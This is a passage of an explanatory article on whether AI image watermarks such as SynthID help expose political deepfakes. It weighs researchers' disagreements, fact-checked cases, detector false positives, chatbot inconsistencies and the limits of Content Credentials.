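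The marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, such as a company that fakes a politician for an advertisement. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, which probably covers a private citizen who does the same as a joke.

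### What the researchers disagree about

Feizi doubts that watermarking is a good use of resources for companies like Google. In the Wired article that TRAILS republished, he suggests that people may have to get used to being unable to reliably flag AI images.

Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the same university, accepts that sophisticated people will always evade detection. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he told Wired. He regards watermarking as harm reduction, useful against less skilled people. Yuxin Wen, then a doctoral student there, said that whether the study was a blow depended on how much people had hoped for from watermarks. Jonas Geiping, who has worked with both, also believes that a watermark can be useful even if it can be broken.

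Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said it was well established that attackers can defeat watermarks. He added that nobody expects watermarking to be enough on its own, but that a robust watermark combined with other technologies would make convincing fakes harder to produce.

Wired also quoted two businessmen who were much more dismissive. Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, said that watermarks fail because people can easily fake, remove or ignore them. Bars Juhasz, a co-founder of Undetectable, said that whole industries, including his own, had sprung up to make sure watermarking doesn't work.

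Several of these people have a stake in whether watermarks work. Goldstein, Wen and Geiping helped create Tree-Ring, one of the watermarks that Feizi's team defeated. Reality Defender sells detection software, which would be in less demand if watermarks worked well. Undetectable sells ways to evade AI detectors, so Juhasz's remark also promotes its business. These interests don't make their arguments wrong.

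Feizi and Goldstein hardly disagree about the experiments, which show how often an attack on a watermark succeeds. Goldstein's argument is about how often people attempt one. Suppose that 60% of political fakes come from generators that add a watermark, that one faker in ten tries to remove it, and that every attempt works. A detector that finds every untouched watermark would still catch 54% of the fakes. With an unbreakable watermark, it would catch only slightly more, 60%. If more companies were persuaded to add the breakable watermark, so that 90% of fakes started with one, the detector would catch 81%.

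The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of fakers who remove the watermark. If half of all fakers removed it, the detector would catch only 30%. Juhasz's claim therefore matters, even though he has an interest in making it. He said in 2023 that companies like his could already offer quick removal services. A cheap service would let unskilled people remove watermarks, which Goldstein expects only sophisticated people to do.

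The calculation also treats all fakes as equally harmful. A government or campaign that plans a fake for the last days before a vote has a strong incentive to remove the watermark or use a generator that never adds one. Goldstein's argument is weakest for that sort of fake and stronger for the many pictures that people make quickly and post without much thought. AI-generated falsehoods now account for nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

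### Fakes that SynthID exposed

In July 2026, users on Reddit and X shared a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, distressed and wrapped in tubes. McConnell was hospitalized after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since, so the picture fitted what many people already suspected. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture.

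In the Ukrainian report *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*, Сизов (2026) writes that Snopes had debunked the McConnell image by the Wednesday of the week it spread, and calls the result a rare but significant victory for Google's deepfake detector. The watermark survived even though people had shared the image as screenshots, which The Next Web attributes to the watermark being in the image data itself.

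This case supports Goldstein's view. Whoever made the picture chose a subject of national interest, reached a large audience and apparently did nothing effective about the watermark. The watermark helped fact-checkers settle the matter, but it did not stop people from sharing the picture widely before it was checked.

In September, a picture on social media showed the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, in a green coat with a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with the Palestinian cause, worn as a hijab. It carried a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). Someone had used AI to edit a real photograph, in which she wore neither the coat nor a headscarf.

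The watermark showed that an OpenAI tool had produced the file, but not which parts were false. Finding those parts required comparing the file with the original photograph. An AI edit that removed a lamp post from the background might have left the same kind of watermark, and a reader who saw only the detector's result couldn't have distinguished the two images.

Full Fact also found SynthID in AI videos from a UK election candidate. Its round-up, which Newswav carried, listed other clues, such as buses that blended into each other and shop signs in gibberish. An attentive viewer might have spotted these without a detector, so the watermark mainly confirmed what viewers could already suspect.

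These examples are all biased toward successes, because fact-checkers can report that a watermark exposed a fake only if the watermark was still there. They show that some people who make political fakes leave the watermark in place, which is enough to refute the idea that watermarks are useless, but they can't show how common that is.

### When the detector flags a disputed picture

The opposite problem arose in October 2026, when Google's detector flagged the five politicians' images as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied it. Full Fact said the images appeared to be real and reported on 21 October that Google had updated the detector after its investigation.

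A politician caught using AI has a motive to deny it, so the denials are weak evidence. "Edited" also covers a wide range of changes. Google said in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that Google Photos would start adding the watermark to pictures that users altered with one of its generative tools. A politician's assistant could use a tool like that to tidy up a background and sincerely believe that the result was still a real photograph.

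But Google's update to the detector suggests that at least some of the flags were errors, since Google would have had little reason to change it if it had been right all five times. The update doesn't show whether the fault was in the decoder, the threshold or some other part of the service, so it is hard to judge how many other pictures it affected.

There is no good reason to call the five images forgeries in the sense of Feizi's study. The politicians shared the images themselves, so a forger would have had to supply the files or tamper with them beforehand, whereas an ordinary false positive can occur without any interference.

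Some false positives are unavoidable. At the 0.1% rate that Google DeepMind used in its published tests, a detector would wrongly flag about one in every 1,000 unmarked photographs. Opening the detector to everyone greatly increases the number of checks, and people are especially likely to check pictures of politicians they distrust. Someone who checks a hundred genuine pictures of an opponent has about a 10% chance of getting at least one false flag, and can publish that result without mentioning the others.

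Other wrong answers have come from the software around the detector. In July 2026 Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory answers about the same video. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reports then testing Gemini with a photograph and a short video of himself and an AI-made image and video of a robot. In each of four chats, he uploaded a real or an AI-made file, asked about the watermark, and then repeated the question with a file of the other kind. Gemini gave the second file the first file's result every time. His colleagues reproduced the fault with other files.

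Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's own tests seemed to confirm this. Schenk suspected that Gemini was mixing up the results after calling the detector, which would mean the watermark itself had worked. Even so, a fact-checker who uploaded a real photograph and then a suspicious one would have received a confident but worthless answer. There's no sign that this fault caused the errors in October.

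Gemini had already given contradictory answers about a political picture in January, when the White House posted a doctored photograph of an activist crying. The Intercept (2026) asked the chatbot about the picture several times. It first answered that the picture contained markers showing manipulation with Google's AI, but by the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the picture. The Intercept took this as a reason to doubt SynthID's reliability. That doubt is fair when applied to the service people were using, but the chatbot's inconsistent answers don't show whether the underlying decoder was also inconsistent.

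People also ask chatbots whether a picture is real without mentioning a watermark, and the chatbot may then judge by appearance. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) report in *AI's blind spot* that a chatbot failed to recognise a fake picture of a Filipino lawmaker that it had generated.

### What a missing watermark means

A picture with no detectable watermark may still be fake, since a faker can choose a generator that doesn't add one or remove the watermark afterwards. Google says that some edits made with its Reimagine tool are too small to mark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. A small edit to a political picture can matter a great deal, for instance if it changes a word on a placard.

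The picture may even carry a watermark that the detector can't read. When Schenk tested Gemini in July 2026, it recognised SynthID only in content from Google's own AI, and checking for OpenAI's version required OpenAI's website. If Gemini found no watermark, the picture could still have come from ChatGPT. Google's public website now reads both versions, but *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for Gemini, still describes the chatbot as limited to content from Google's AI.

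Content Credentials, a different approach from watermarking, are signed records that follow the C2PA standard. A camera or editing program attaches a statement of how it made or changed the file and signs it cryptographically, so that software can tell if someone later alters the statement. Google Photos shows users which company signed the information. According to Google, a picture from a Pixel 10 phone will by default appear as "Media captured with a camera", and one altered with its generative tools as "Edited with AI tools".

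These records can hold much more information than a watermark, but they are far easier to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials, and some websites strip such data from uploaded pictures. Had the McConnell image carried only Content Credentials, the first shared screenshot would have lacked them. The older IPTC metadata that photographers use for captions and copyright is weaker still, since anyone can edit or delete it, as Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* warns.

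A missing watermark can still be weak evidence that a picture is real. The detector in the earlier example caught 54% of fakes. If a fact-checker receives 100 fakes and 100 real pictures, and the detector flags 54 of the fakes, the other 46 are among 146 unflagged pictures. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to about 32%. That may help the fact-checker decide which picture to examine first, but it is too weak to justify publishing that a picture is real. A clean result doesn't help with fakes made by someone who knows how to avoid watermarks.

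### False confidence and labels that nobody sees

Some critics argue that this weak evidence will do more harm than good because people will treat it as strong. The Polish article *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (iMagazine, 2026) calls Google's detector a trap that will give malicious people the best certificate of authenticity. Someone could make a fake picture with a generator that doesn't add the watermark, run it through Google's site and post the clean result beside it.

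Ziv (2026) raises a related objection in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, that people may put too much trust in content marked as genuine. A signed record can correctly show that a camera took a picture even if the camera was pointed at a screen or the caption names the wrong city.

This objection is more serious than the complaint that watermarks are breakable, because a better watermark could make it worse. As the detector catches more fakes, people will trust a clean result more, and a faker will gain more by getting one. Even so, the objection's force depends heavily on whether the detector's website reports a clean result as "No SynthID found," which is accurate, or "not AI," which would be false. The objection also seems to rest too readily on the assumption that people can't learn the difference, and abandoning the watermark would have deprived Snopes of its clearest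 evidence about the McConnell picture.

Colman's complaint that people can ignore watermarks has largely proved correct. Ordinary voters learn of a hidden watermark only if a platform detects it and labels the image, or if someone else checks for it and publishes the result. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that platforms have fallen short of their promises to label AI content. It also notes that OpenAI considers no single provenance technique sufficient, which is close to what Farid said in 2023.

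In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermarks from its AI content, while the invisible SynthID watermark stays, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. The change may not help determined fakers much, because they can quickly crop out a visible mark anyway. It matters more when someone makes a picture as a joke and strangers pass it on as news. A visible mark might have stayed on the picture and warned them, but without one they may have to suspect something and use a detector.

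### Watermarks and actual elections

The 2024 elections were a poor test of watermarks. Google gave journalists and early testers a public-facing detector only in 2025, according to the broadcasters' association EBU. It added detection to Gemini, Chrome and Search from late that year, and OpenAI did not adopt SynthID until May 2026. A voter who saw a suspicious picture in October 2024 could not upload it to the detection website that exists now, however robust the watermark might have been.

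By the US midterms of 3 November 2026, the tools were much better. Google had opened its detector to everyone four weeks earlier, and Meta had called AI transparency one of its priorities for the elections. In the McConnell case, a watermark had helped settle an argument about a political image within days.

None of the cases here measures whether watermarks changed what voters believed or how quickly platforms acted. To find out, researchers would need to follow marked and unmarked fakes from their first appearance, including those that fact-checkers missed, and compare how far each kind spread before and after someone identified it. Counting successful detections would not be enough, because a detection may change very little if most people have already seen the picture.
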